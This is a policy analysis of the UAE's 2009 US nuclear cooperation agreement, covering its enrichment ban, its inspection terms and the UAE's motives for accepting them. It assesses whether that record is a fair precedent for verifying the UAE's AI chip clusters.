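# The UAE's nuclear "gold standard" and Additional Protocol as a precedent for inspecting AI computing clusters

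## What is being compared, and who makes the comparison?

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE), an oil-rich Gulf federation with close defence ties to the United States, promised Washington that it would neither enrich uranium nor reprocess spent reactor fuel. Either process can turn a civilian nuclear programme into a source of bomb material. In the same year it signed an agreement giving international inspectors wider rights than the basic rules require. In return it could buy American nuclear technology. Since 2025 the UAE has been building one of the world's largest sites for AI computing, filled with American chips, and its officials cite the nuclear record as a reason to trust the country with those chips too. Some parts of that record are more relevant to AI than others.

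### The nuclear terms

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, and a weapon needs about 90%. Enrichment plants raise the share, usually by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges, and the same machines can produce both reactor fuel and weapons material. Enriching uranium for reactor fuel takes well over half of the separation work needed for a bomb, so a state with such a plant is closer to a weapon than one would guess from the percentages.

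Reprocessing opens a second route to a bomb, through plutonium. Some of the uranium in a running reactor turns into plutonium, and a large power reactor discharges roughly 200 kilograms of it a year in intensely radioactive spent fuel. International inspectors treat eight kilograms as enough for one device. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the spent fuel so that it can be used in new fuel or weapons. A state that runs its reactors on imported fuel and leaves the spent fuel intact gets electricity without a ready supply of either bomb material.

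The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, bans neither process. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Each of these states signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which it declares all its nuclear material and inspectors verify that none has gone missing. Energy for Growth Hub's *The UAE is a successful non proliferation model for nuclear newcomers* (2025) describes the treaty and these agreements as the foundation of the system.

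Inspections are weakest on whatever a state leaves out of its declaration. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside inspected facilities until 1991. The IAEA's member states responded with the Additional Protocol, a further, voluntary agreement meant to expose undeclared work. Stein's *U.S. – UAE Nuclear Cooperation* (2009) lists short-notice visits and environmental sampling among the powers the protocol gives inspectors.

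Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires a cooperation agreement, known as a "123 agreement", with a country before it can receive significant US nuclear exports. Lovering (2026), in *A Short Half-Life for the "Gold Standard"*, recalls that she and two colleagues once called the logic an "elementary bargain": superior commercial technology in exchange for strict security standards and international safeguards. On those terms, she writes, the United States exported more than 60 commercial reactors to 17 countries. The UAE's agreement went further by including a promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, and people in the field came to call a 123 agreement with that promise the "gold standard". In July 2026 the United States announced a 123 agreement with Saudi Arabia that does not rule out enrichment, which prompted Lovering's title.

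The UAE built the Barakah plant in Abu Dhabi, the first nuclear power station in the Arab world, under its bargain. A consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation, with American firms among its partners, supplied the four reactors. They generate 40 terawatt-hours a year, about a quarter of the country's electricity, according to the UAE Embassy's fact sheet *The “Gold Standard” UAE-US Partnership for Secure Nuclear Energy* (2025).

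### Chips, clusters and compute verification

AI chips are processors built to do enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. Companies network thousands of them into clusters, which they use to train AI models and then to run them for customers. The industry calls the resulting computing power "compute". The main ingredients of advanced AI are data, algorithms, chips and data centres. Of these, the United States had a monopoly only on the design of advanced chips in mid-2025, according to *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy*, a column from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Chips are therefore where Washington can set conditions, much as it does with reactor technology.

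The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that the largest AI data centre in the world in May 2025 had around 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The US government's El Capitan supercomputer, which simulates nuclear weapons among other things, ran on 44,000 chips from AMD. G42, the company at the centre of the UAE's AI projects, is building the campus in Abu Dhabi, which is to draw five gigawatts. American cloud companies are to use much of it. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (July 2026) puts the power draw of 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips at about 100 megawatts. At that ratio, a full campus would hold some 1.75 million of them. The U.S. Department of Commerce expects the site to run partly on nuclear power, so the UAE's nuclear programme may end up supplying electricity to its AI programme.

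Compute verification means checking what AI chips a party holds, where they are, and whether their use complies with an agreement. These checks get harder in roughly that order. An inspector on site can count servers and read serial numbers. It is much harder to see whether a given rack spent last month training a new model, answering customers' questions or running simulations for an army, and the operator has ordinary commercial reasons to keep that from outsiders. No international agency does this for AI. The nearest thing in the UAE is a voluntary monitoring system that G42 is piloting with American partners, which reports to the United States.

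### Who cites the nuclear record

Emirati officials began making the comparison soon after President Trump announced the campus in Abu Dhabi in mid-May 2025. Critics in Washington asked whether the chips would leak to China. On 28 May the UAE's ambassador to the United States responded in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025), promising "regular audits, third-party validations, and active oversight by both nations' governments". He added that none of this was new, since the UAE already operated advanced American weapons and cooperated on a civilian nuclear programme "with strict safeguards". A week later, in an op-ed for Fox News, he repeated the promise and named the 2009 agreement as part of the precedent.

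The UAE Embassy has since made the argument a regular part of its page on AI cooperation, *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, which lists the 2009 agreement under the heading "Track Record of Trust" with two other examples. One is GlobalFoundries, an Emirati-backed company that makes classified microchips for the US military in New York and Vermont. The other is a US customs post in Abu Dhabi where, the embassy notes, American officers conduct inspections and enforce American law. The customs post is arguably the most literal precedent of the three for foreign inspectors on Emirati soil, but its officers inspect travellers bound for the United States, not the activities of the Emirati state.

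The nuclear term "gold standard" is now used for AI as well. After the Commerce Department approved a first large sale of chips to G42 in November 2025, the U.S.-U.A.E. Business Council's *U.S.-U.A.E. AI Collaboration Leaps Forward* referred to a new "Gold Standard" for securing AI models, chips, data and access. The ambassador's statement, published by the UAE Embassy, contains almost the same sentence, so the two are better counted as one source. He used the phrase again in a May 2026 speech announcing that the first chips had arrived.

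American officials have repeated some of this. *UAE is a preferred partner in the AI race* (Gamble, 2025) reports a July 2025 interview in which Doug Burgum, the US Interior Secretary, listed "a 1-2-3 agreement on nuclear" among the signs of "great alignment" between the two countries. A joint working group met in March 2026. *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* (Middle East AI News), which summarises a State Department account of the meeting, says both governments regard G42's compliance framework as "gold-standard". This endorsement is warmer than Burgum's, but it concerns a company's security rules and is not based on any claim about reactors.

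David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, came closer to the language of inspection, though he did not mention the UAE's nuclear programme. He argued that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with the diversion of chips to China, The National (2025) reported. Ronald Reagan made that slogan famous in arms control talks with the Soviet Union. Sacks's reason was that AI hardware is bulky, "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase". This seems right for counting chips, but it does not address how they are used once installed.

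Nearly everyone in this list wants the chip sales to go ahead, so their testimony should carry somewhat less weight. Independent analysts have been more guarded and have mostly approached the question in other ways. CFR's June 2025 column contrasts nuclear policy with AI policy. According to the column, Washington relied on non-proliferation during the Cold War to keep new entrants out, but now wants American AI technology to spread so that Chinese technology does not. If that is right, the 2009 agreement belongs to a strategy that the United States has dropped for AI, and it would be odd to expect chip sales to carry the same conditions. The column does not draw that conclusion or discuss the agreement.

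Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy doubts that safeguards can hold. It sees no reliable way to ensure that none of the advanced technology Washington licenses for a Gulf government ends up elsewhere. The New Lines Institute is more hopeful. Its January 2026 report proposes writing chip trackers into the bilateral rules and building on the UAE's existing export controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. This argument for verification relies on Emirati export law rather than on Barakah.

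### Two precedents under one name

The Emirati argument is reasonable in its general form. Energy for Growth Hub describes a feedback loop in nuclear power, in which a state that keeps to international norms earns trust, and that trust brings further access to technology. The embassy extends this reasoning from nuclear power to AI. The extension works only if the trust applies to the state's general conduct and not just to the particular promises it kept. Those promises were of two different kinds.

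One was the UAE's renunciation of a capability, made in a treaty with the United States. The Washington Institute calls this a crucial prerequisite for getting American nuclear equipment and services. The AI counterpart would be a limit on what the UAE may own or do, such as a ceiling on the number of chips in the country or a promise not to train models above a certain size. No such limit is on offer. The purpose of the Abu Dhabi campus is to have a great deal of compute, and in July 2026 Washington lifted most of its remaining licence requirements on chip exports to the UAE.

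The other was inspection. The UAE let outsiders check what it was doing, chiefly through its agreements with the IAEA. For AI, the counterpart is compute verification. A state can accept either commitment without the other. Japan has an Additional Protocol in force, but it also enriches uranium and reprocesses spent fuel. A state could also promise not to build an enrichment plant and then refuse the visits that would show whether it had kept its word.

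People conflate the UAE's ban on enrichment and reprocessing with its Additional Protocol because the "gold standard" label is sometimes used to cover both. The UAE embassy's nuclear fact sheet explains the "Gold Standard" by citing IAEA oversight and the ban in the same sentence. NUS Middle East Institute's commentary *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) treats them separately, criticizing the Saudi agreement first for lacking the gold standard and then for not requiring the Additional Protocol.

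The UAE's pledge not to enrich uranium and its acceptance of inspections support each other. Once a state has forsworn enrichment, an inspector who finds a centrifuge plant has found a violation, whatever the plant was for. Inspectors of an AI cluster in the UAE would expect to find huge numbers of chips, so they would always have to establish how the chips were being used. If an AI agreement copied only the inspections, inspectors would have a harder job than under the nuclear agreement, and the host would probably need more patience.

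The checks also differ in purpose. IAEA safeguards exist to catch the host state misusing its own nuclear programme. The new "gold standard" for AI is about securing chips, models and data, and the worry behind it is that a third party, usually China, will get hold of American technology. Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, says on the embassy's AI page that G42's monitoring system should show that nobody is using the clusters in breach of American export rules. A government can sincerely welcome that sort of check, because it also wants to prevent theft, and still resist one aimed at its own conduct. The San Francisco Declaration, which the UAE signed in November 2026 alongside the United States, Japan, India and others, has a similar focus on security, with the stated purpose of combating the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology (Combs, 2026, in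 *The National*).

Al Otaiba and his colleagues cite the nuclear record to argue that the UAE should receive chips, not that it should admit inspectors with IAEA-like powers to its data centres. Since July 2026 they have had less need to offer such access. Someone who hopes for international checks on large AI clusters has to ask instead whether a state that opened its nuclear programme to intrusive inspection would do the same for its AI programme, including its own use of the clusters.

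## What did the UAE give up in 2009, and what did it get?

The UAE renounced enrichment before it had a nuclear agreement with Washington. According to *UAE unveils nuclear white paper* (2008), in the business magazine MEED, the cabinet endorsed a white paper on nuclear energy in March 2008 after six months of consultation with the IAEA and eight governments, including the United States, Russia, China and South Korea. In the paper, the government pledged to forgo domestic enrichment and reprocessing and to buy its fuel abroad on long-term contracts. It published the paper on 20 April and repeated the pledge the next day in a memorandum of understanding with Washington. The memorandum was not legally binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2010 briefing *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*.

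Condoleezza Rice, then US Secretary of State, and the Emirati foreign minister signed a first version of the 123 agreement on 15 January 2009, five days before the Bush administration left office. The UAE's renunciation of enrichment appeared only in the preamble, as a reference to the white paper, and critics in Congress and elsewhere argued that a pledge there might not be binding, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact* (2009). World Nuclear News' *USA signs 123 Agreement with UAE* made the ban sound firmer than it was by reporting that the agreement's terms stopped the UAE from enriching uranium and let the United States cancel if the UAE went back on its word.

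After President Obama took office, the two governments reopened the text. Hillary Clinton and Steven Chu, his secretaries of state and energy, wrote that the purpose was "principally to add a provision explicitly prohibiting" enrichment, reprocessing and the facilities for them. Their memorandum is printed with the agreement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009). The provision became Article 7. Yousef Al Otaiba, the ambassador who now cites the agreement in support of chip sales, signed the new version on 21 May 2009. Congress had 90 days of continuous session to block it and did not. The UAE wrote the ban into its own law in October, and the agreement entered into force on 17 December 2009, when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes.

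The substance changed little between January and May, since the UAE had already publicly promised not to enrich uranium. It mainly lost the option of arguing later that it had only announced a policy.

### The concessions

US law sets nine conditions for a 123 agreement with a state that has no nuclear weapons (listed in Kerr and Nikitin 2026, *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*). Those conditions already required much of what the UAE accepted. Some further terms came from a 1981 US agreement with Egypt, and two had no precedent in any US agreement. Several of these terms are in the Agreed Minute, an annex with the same legal force as the articles.

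| Term | What it covers | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| No enrichment or reprocessing without US consent (Article 6) | US-linked material | US law requires it |
| No sensitive facilities or related activities (Article 7) | All of the UAE's territory | New in 2009 |
| IAEA safeguards (Article 10) | All nuclear activity under UAE control | US law requires it |
| Additional Protocol before US export licences (Agreed Minute) | All exports under the agreement | New in 2009 |
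| US right to reclaim exports (Article 13) | US-supplied items, and fissionable material made with them | US law requires it, but for fewer kinds of breach |
| US right to have material removed (Agreed Minute) | Fissionable material under the agreement | Egypt, 1981 |

"US-linked" material here means material that the United States supplied, or that someone used or produced in American equipment.

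Article 7, the core of the "gold standard", bars the UAE from possessing "sensitive nuclear facilities" on its territory. The agreement defines these as plants for enrichment, reprocessing, producing heavy water (which lets a reactor run on unenriched uranium) or fabricating fuel that contains plutonium. The article also bars the UAE from activities there "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, which presumably includes laboratory research. The UAE may still prospect for uranium, and the agreement lists this as an area for American help. Article 7 also does not stop the UAE from buying a share in an enrichment company abroad.

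Article 6, the usual term in American agreements, covers items linked to US supply, such as US-supplied uranium or plutonium from a US-supplied reactor. A Korean reactor with American pumps might fall outside it, depending on which items the two governments had designated as equipment. That question doesn't arise under Article 7, which applies throughout the UAE's territory whatever the origin of the goods. Most conditions on AI chips resemble Article 6 in that they apply to American hardware, so they would not cover a cluster built from another country's chips.

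An enrichment plant from a French supplier would violate Article 7 as surely as one from an American supplier. Arms Control Today reported a criticism that seems to miss this, that the restriction does not apply to other potential suppliers such as France. The criticism is stronger when applied to the remedies. If the UAE materially violates Article 7, or most of the other main articles, or its safeguards agreement with the IAEA, Article 13 lets the United States stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and of fissionable material made with it, and terminate the agreement on 90 days' written notice. The United States may not take back French or Korean equipment, and it has no power to close the offending plant.

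Those remedies have limits. Washington must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. It must also consider whether the violation was deliberate and, if it was not, try to give the UAE a reasonable time to correct it. The UAE, however, cannot leave the agreement at will. There is no withdrawal clause, and a party can give the 90-day notice only if the other has committed a violation or, in the case of the United States, if the UAE detonates a nuclear device.

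The removal right is more intrusive because the United States can use it even if the UAE has broken no promise. The United States may have fissionable material under the agreement shipped out of the UAE if it considers that "exceptional circumstances of concern from a nonproliferation standpoint" require it. The material may go to the United States, which must then pay for it, or to a third country that both governments accept. Washington alone judges whether the circumstances are exceptional. The text gives no examples, but a regional war or a change of regime in Abu Dhabi would be obvious candidates.

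The agreement has a 30-year term, which Kerr and Nikitin say expires on 17 December 2039. The governments may agree to extend it, but it does not renew automatically. Under Article 17, the enrichment ban, the safeguards, the ban on military use, the right of return and the whole Agreed Minute can outlast the term. They continue for as long as any nuclear item under the agreement, which could be a single American coolant pump at Barakah, remains in the UAE or under its control, unless both governments agree that the item no longer matters for safeguards.

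NTI, an American non-proliferation group, describes the UAE as "permanently relinquishing" enrichment and reprocessing. That slightly overstates it, since the ban would lapse after 2039 if the UAE got rid of every item covered by the 2009 agreement. The UAE's reactors are meant to run for 60 years, so the difference may not matter much before the 2080s.

Under Article 12, nothing in the agreement affects either party's "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In promising not to enrich uranium, the UAE therefore did not concede that it lacked the right to do so.

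Members of Congress also wanted the UAE to tighten its export controls, but the agreement mentions export control only as a field for cooperation. Brad Sherman, who chaired the House subcommittee on non-proliferation, complained that the administration had "missed an opportunity" to require tighter controls, and pointed to Iranian front companies that obtained sensitive technology through Emirati territory. The UAE had passed a stronger export control law in 2007, but by July 2010 it had not issued the implementing regulations, according to the Congressional Research Service. This gap is arguably more relevant to AI chips than the enrichment ban, because the main American worry about chips is diversion to a third country.

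### Inspections before exports

The Agreed Minute required the UAE to bring the Additional Protocol into force and end its Small Quantities Protocol before the United States would license any nuclear export under the agreement. A Small Quantities Protocol is for states with little or no nuclear material, and it suspends most of the detailed provisions of a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The UAE had signed one in 2002, when it had little to inspect, and keeping it would have left most of the basic inspection rules suspended.

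This sequence let the United States use its leverage while it still had something to withhold. A supplier that ships first and asks for inspections later has to rely on the buyer's goodwill, or on threats to cut off spare parts and fuel. With chips, the United States had the same kind of leverage until it lifted most of its licence requirements for the UAE in July 2026.

The UAE signed the Additional Protocol in April 2009 and completed the first step by bringing it into force on 20 December 2010, about a year after the agreement entered into force. The second step is harder to match with the text. According to the IAEA's *Agreement Between the United Arab Emirates and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021), the Small Quantities Protocol became non-operational on 16 February 2017, and the UAE and the agency formally rescinded it on 6 September 2021.

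American suppliers are very unlikely to have waited that long. In May 2012 Westinghouse, the American reactor company, applied to export reactor internals, coolant pumps and control equipment for four APR1400 reactors, the same number and model the UAE had ordered for Barakah, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Application for a License To Export Nuclear Reactor Major Components and Equipment* (2012). The notice does not show whether the licence was granted. But the first Barakah reactor was operating in 2020, so if it contains Westinghouse's parts, the licence for them came before the formal rescission and very probably before 2017.

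Perhaps the two governments treated the protocol as finished at some earlier date. If they did not, the United States in effect waived half of its own precondition. The practical harm was probably small, because the Additional Protocol was already in force and the country had little nuclear material before the fuel arrived. If the sequence is copied for AI, a supplier government whose companies have orders to fill may itself fail to enforce a condition.

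### Inspection by another state

Accepting inspectors from the IAEA, an international agency to which the UAE belongs, is different from accepting inspectors from a foreign government. The 2009 agreement provides for both. Under Article 10, if either government learns that the IAEA has stopped or will stop applying safeguards in the UAE "for any reason", the two must consult and immediately make arrangements, with the IAEA or between themselves, that give equivalent assurance.

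The Agreed Minute sets out what the United States may do in that case. It becomes a "safeguarding state". A second state may join it if the UAE approves and that state has its own nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. A safeguarding state has these rights:

- Its officials may review the design of any equipment supplied under the agreement, and of any facility that will use, process or store US-linked nuclear material.
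- It may require the UAE to keep and produce records and reports that help to account for the material.
- It may designate inspectors, who are to have access to "all places and data necessary" to account for the material. They may inspect the equipment and facilities, install devices and make their own measurements.

The UAE may reject inspectors whom the United States names, but it may not "unreasonably withhold" acceptance. This is much weaker than an unrestricted veto, since a government that refused every candidate would be in breach. Emirati staff accompany the inspectors if either side asks. The American rights are suspended once both governments agree that a new IAEA arrangement meets the need, and the stated preference is to return inspections to the IAEA alone.

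The United States also has a narrower right to information that applies at all times. If Washington asks, the UAE must authorise the IAEA to tell it how safeguards are working within the scope of the agreement. Either government can also ask the other for a report on its inventories. The United States must keep what it learns confidential, as far as its laws allow, and aim to protect it as well as the UAE or the IAEA would.

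These fallback safeguards are the part of the 2009 agreement that most resembles an American inspection of Emirati AI clusters, which would also put foreign officials on site with access to records and their own instruments. They are a weaker precedent than they look, partly because the listed rights serve to account for material, which in AI terms is closer to counting chips than to finding out what the chips compute. The governments also aim for a system "equivalent in scope and effect" to the IAEA's, but the list includes nothing like the Additional Protocol's search for undeclared activity.

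The UAE also agreed to American inspectors only as a contingency, for a situation it had every reason to think would never arise. That is much easier than agreeing to have them every month.

The fallback safeguards were probably a routine term. US law requires a guarantee that safeguards on American exports will continue in perpetuity, and the State Department's assessment of the agreement treats the fallback safeguards as part of meeting that requirement. President Obama's message to Congress went through the agreement's unusual features one by one without mentioning them. If the term was routine, it is little evidence that the UAE was unusually open to inspection. It is somewhat better evidence that states in general will accept inspection by a foreign government, at least as a remote possibility, when they must do so to get the technology.

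### What the UAE received

Most of the American commitments were less firm. Ellen Tauscher, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, told a House committee that the agreement did not commit either party to transfer anything to the other, and that Washington would decide on exports later, case by case, under its usual licensing procedures (Tauscher, 2009, *US - UAE Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*). When the agreement entered into force, the UAE took on firm prohibitions and in return became eligible for American nuclear exports.

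A reliable fuel supply mattered most to the UAE, which had just given up making its own fuel. Article 4 obliges the United States only to try ("shall endeavor") to provide that supply, by taking whatever steps are needed and practicable, including exporting fuel on time. The United States made an even weaker commitment on spent fuel, agreeing to consider ways of helping with storage and disposal. When the two governments decide how much fuel the UAE may hold, they must take into account the constraints created by its decision not to enrich or reprocess.

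At the UAE's request, the United States gave advance consent for it to send spent fuel to France or Britain for storage or reprocessing, if those countries agree. This eased one drawback of giving up reprocessing, which is that spent fuel otherwise accumulates at home. The UAE must notify Washington of each shipment and get further American consent before bringing back any recovered plutonium. Either government can end the arrangement if it sees a serious proliferation or security concern. Negotiators modelled the terms on a 1984 agreement with Norway.

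The agreement also made it possible for the UAE to import American reactors, reactor components and low-enriched fuel, but it excludes classified nuclear data and the technology for enrichment or reprocessing. The United States promised not to use its consent rights to gain a commercial advantage. Buyers that depend on a single supplier of advanced chips might want a similar assurance.

South Korea gained the most commercially. On 27 December 2009, ten days after the agreement entered into force, the Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation (ENEC), the state company running the programme, awarded the Barakah contract to a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO). The price was $20.4 billion (Dunlop, 2009, *SKorean-led group wins 20.4-billion-dollar UAE nuclear deal*). It covered construction, commissioning and initial fuel for four 1,400-megawatt reactors, with much of it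 at a fixed price, according to ENEC's *UAE Selects Korea Electric Power Corp. as Prime Team as Prime Contractor*. South Korea's government expected another $20 billion over 60 years for operating and maintaining the plant. Reports of a "$40 billion" deal combine the two amounts.

A Korean reactor still depended on American permission. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the United Arab Emirates*, South Korea had imported Westinghouse's System-80 reactors from the late 1970s, and its engineers developed the APR1400 from a later, US-certified version, the System 80+. Westinghouse was also a supplier in KEPCO's consortium. US law requires a 123 agreement for exports of critical reactor parts as well as whole reactors, so without one the UAE could not have bought this plant as designed. Similarly, American export law still applies to the advanced chips in a data centre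 that a foreign company builds and runs.

The American share of the $20.4 billion is unclear. The UAE Embassy credits the 123 agreement with over $2.75 billion in contracts for 175 US companies in 33 states, including Westinghouse, Bechtel, Lightbridge and CH2M. That sum equals about 13% of the price of Barakah, but it includes work the UAE bought outside KEPCO's contract. Some of it also had little to do with the agreement. CH2M Hill, which managed the early stages of the programme for the UAE, won its contract in October 2008, before either version of the agreement was signed, and worked under a separate US authorisation that does not require a 123 agreement.

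### The equal-terms clause

The UAE received one more assurance, which American negotiators again took from the Egyptian agreement. In the Agreed Minute, the United States "confirms" that its terms for the UAE "shall be no less favorable in scope and effect" than those it gives any other Middle Eastern state without nuclear weapons in a nuclear cooperation agreement. The exact wording matters now because of the 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia.

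If a neighbour gets better terms, the UAE may ask for full details, and the United States must provide them as far as its own laws and its agreements with the neighbour allow. The UAE may then ask for talks, and the United States must consult with it "regarding the possibility of amending this Agreement" to restore equality. The United States may still decline to make a change, because under Article 14 the terms may "only be amended as agreed between the Parties". Press accounts sometimes describe this as a right to renegotiate, which overstates what the text gives the UAE.

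The UAE could fairly argue that the first sentence is an obligation in its own right. The United States confirmed that the UAE's terms *shall be* no less favourable, so if it gave a neighbour better terms and then refused to amend the UAE's agreement, it would be breaking its word whatever the consultations produced. This argument would carry weight in diplomacy, but it is hard to see what the UAE could do with it legally. Article 13 allows a party to terminate over violations of Articles 5 to 10 or of an IAEA safeguards agreement, but not over a breach of the equal-terms clause. Article 15 leaves disputes to negotiation and other peaceful means, with no binding arbitration.

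Another reason the equal-terms clause adds less than it first appears to is that Article 14 already lets either government call for a review of the agreement at any time, including in light of regional developments. The clause also gives the UAE a claim to see the neighbour's terms and a written standard to hold Washington to. The UAE remains bound by Article 7 until the two governments amend it. If they agreed to loosen the enrichment ban, US law would require the State Department to produce a new proliferation assessment of the amended agreement.

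## Why did the UAE agree, and what does that reveal about it?

The UAE publicly renounced uranium enrichment more than a year before it signed a binding ban, so American pressure explains only part of what it did. Emirati officials spoke mostly of electricity and setting a good example. American officials and outside analysts have also pointed to the country's fear of Iran, its interest in prestige and its need to overcome a reputation for smuggling. These explanations are compatible, and most are probably true. They differ in what they imply about AI, because a government that gives up something it never wanted shows little about how it would treat something it values.

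### A promise that cost little

The UAE had no enrichment programme to close. The State Department found "virtually no indigenous science and technology base in the nuclear area" in its proliferation assessment, which went to Congress with the agreement and appears in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009). The country had no fissionable material and no plants to make reactor fuel. It expected to hire a foreign consortium to build, operate and partly own its first reactors while Emiratis learned the work. An enrichment plant was many years away and would probably have cost more than buying fuel for a handful of reactors.

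Jordan, which was negotiating with Washington at about the same time, had more to give up than the UAE. Stein reported an estimated 70,000 tonnes of uranium in central Jordan, and some Jordanian officials wanted the country to host a regional enrichment centre. Like the UAE, Jordan had signed a memorandum about relying on the market for fuel, but it was reluctant to turn that into a binding ban. Senator Russell Feingold understood that Jordan considered its right to enrich non-negotiable, according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Proposed U.S.-UAE Agreement on Civilian Nuclear Cooperation* (2010), the record of an October 2009 hearing. In its written answer to him, the State Department did not dispute this.

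Jordan brought the Additional Protocol into force in 1998, twelve years before the UAE, so general hostility to oversight can't explain Jordan's reluctance to accept the ban. Both countries also had other suppliers to turn to. They most likely answered differently because the ban would have forced Jordan to give up a project it cared about.

Buying fuel abroad still carried some risk. The UAE relied on Qatar for 60% of its natural gas, and its officials cited security of supply as a reason to seek other energy sources. Stein pointed out that forgoing enrichment left the country just as exposed to interruptions in the uranium market. Feingold thought it "common sense" that any country dependent on nuclear power would eventually want its own fuel supply, whatever it promised beforehand. Supply is less of a worry for uranium than for gas, since reactor fuel is compact enough to stockpile and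 several countries sell it. The UAE also hedged slightly by pledging $10 million in August 2008 towards an international fuel bank, a reserve of low-enriched uranium for countries whose supply fails.

Inspections also seemed unlikely to burden the UAE much. Harold McFarlane, a nuclear scientist at the Idaho National Laboratory, told the senators that monitoring the kind of reactor the UAE wanted would be "very simple" and would mostly involve counting fuel items. The UAE had no designs of its own for inspectors to see and no known military nuclear work.

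The government was also in a hurry. It estimated that it would need 40 gigawatts of generating capacity by 2020, up from 16, with demand growing by 9% a year, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officials had concluded that there was too little gas available, that burning oil at home would sacrifice export revenue, and that solar and wind could meet only 6 or 7% of peak demand. They wanted the first nuclear plant running by 2017. A long argument with Washington about enrichment would have threatened that schedule over an enrichment plant the UAE had no plans to build. Outsiders could not fully check the government's reasoning, because it never published the cost analysis behind its choice of nuclear power.

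Prestige probably mattered too. Nour Eid, an independent researcher who has written on nuclear ambitions in the Middle East, told the German broadcaster DW in 2026 that the UAE's pursuit of nuclear power was always more about being the first Arab nation to develop it than about military ambitions. The strict terms added to the prestige, and the government advertised them. In its 2008 white paper, it said it hoped to establish "a new model" for countries without nuclear power. On the day of the signing, the UAE Embassy's *President Obama advances US-UAE Bilateral Nuclear Energy Agreement* (2009) described the country's "new global gold standard".

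### Iran and American protection

The UAE could probably have had reactors on easier terms. Its January 2008 nuclear cooperation agreement with France mentioned the renunciation of enrichment only in the preamble, and it signed another agreement with South Korea in June 2009. The Congressional Research Service thought it unlikely that an American refusal would seriously undermine the programme, and all three witnesses at the Senate hearing agreed that other suppliers were ready to step in. They were partly wrong, because the Korean reactor the UAE chose in December 2009 depended on American permission. But the UAE accepted the American terms before it had chosen a reactor, which suggests it wanted more from the United States than nuclear hardware.

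The most obvious possible reason is that the UAE wanted American protection. Iran had seized three islands in 1971 that the UAE claims. The UAE signed a defence pact with the United States in 1994, and American forces used its Al Dhafra air base. In 2007 and 2008 the Bush administration notified Congress of possible arms sales to the UAE worth more than $19.4 billion, including a missile defence system that the United States had never sold abroad.

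The UAE was also Iran's largest trading partner, and it forbade the use of its territory for an attack on Iranian nuclear sites. Stein describes a foreign policy that balanced trade with Iran against defence ties with the United States. The nuclear agreement suited that policy. Vann Van Diepen, the State Department official responsible for non-proliferation, told the senators that the Emirati commitment was "a marked contrast to Iran". The UAE could give Washington that contrast without breaking off trade or denouncing Tehran.

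The evidence for this motive is circumstantial. No Emirati official has said on record that the UAE gave up enrichment in exchange for protection, and the foreign minister flatly denied that rivalry was behind the programme. But he was talking about why the UAE wanted reactors, and a government can want reactors for electricity and still accept strict terms to please an ally. Ambassador Al Otaiba came closest to acknowledging this motive in the embassy's 2009 statement, where he called the partnership one of "shared security and economic interests".

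### Dubai and the doubts in Congress

The UAE had a particular reason to reassure Congress. Only a few years before it renounced enrichment, centrifuge parts for other countries' enrichment programmes had moved through its territory. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading scientist in Pakistan's nuclear programme, had run a black market that sold nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and most of its equipment passed through Dubai. Stein reports that Khan's associate Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir managed the exports from Dubai and Malaysia, and that suppliers sent centrifuge parts to Dubai with certificates that falsely named the final user. The network then repackaged the parts there and shipped them on.

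The network became public in 2004, but smuggling to Iran continued. In September 2008 American prosecutors unsealed charges against a group that had allegedly used the Mayrow Trading Company, in one of Dubai's free trade zones, to send American electronics to Iran. Mayrow and three other companies took turns placing orders so that no single buyer would attract attention. The shipments included about 12,000 microcontrollers and more than 5,000 integrated circuits, which are smaller and easier to hide than a rack of AI servers. American officials said the same kinds of parts had turned up in roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan.

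Emirati officials had also learned that Congress could quickly turn against them. In 2006 the executive branch approved a deal for state-owned Dubai Ports World to take over operations at six American ports, but lawmakers objected so fiercely that the company sold the American business. Three years later the UAE reportedly asked the Bush administration not to send the nuclear agreement to Congress until President Obama had taken office. In April 2009 a video showed a member of Abu Dhabi's ruling family torturing an Afghan grain merchant, and some members of Congress asked whether the agreement should go ahead.

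Ileana Ros-Lehtinen, a Republican from Florida, introduced the most demanding bill. It would have held up the agreement until the president certified that the UAE had improved its export controls and stopped transfers of weapons technology to Iran. By July 2009 the bill had only nine co-sponsors, and that month Ros-Lehtinen co-sponsored a resolution approving the agreement. The enrichment ban had become part of the text in the meantime, which may have changed her mind. Edward Markey, a Democrat, introduced an unsuccessful resolution to block the agreement.

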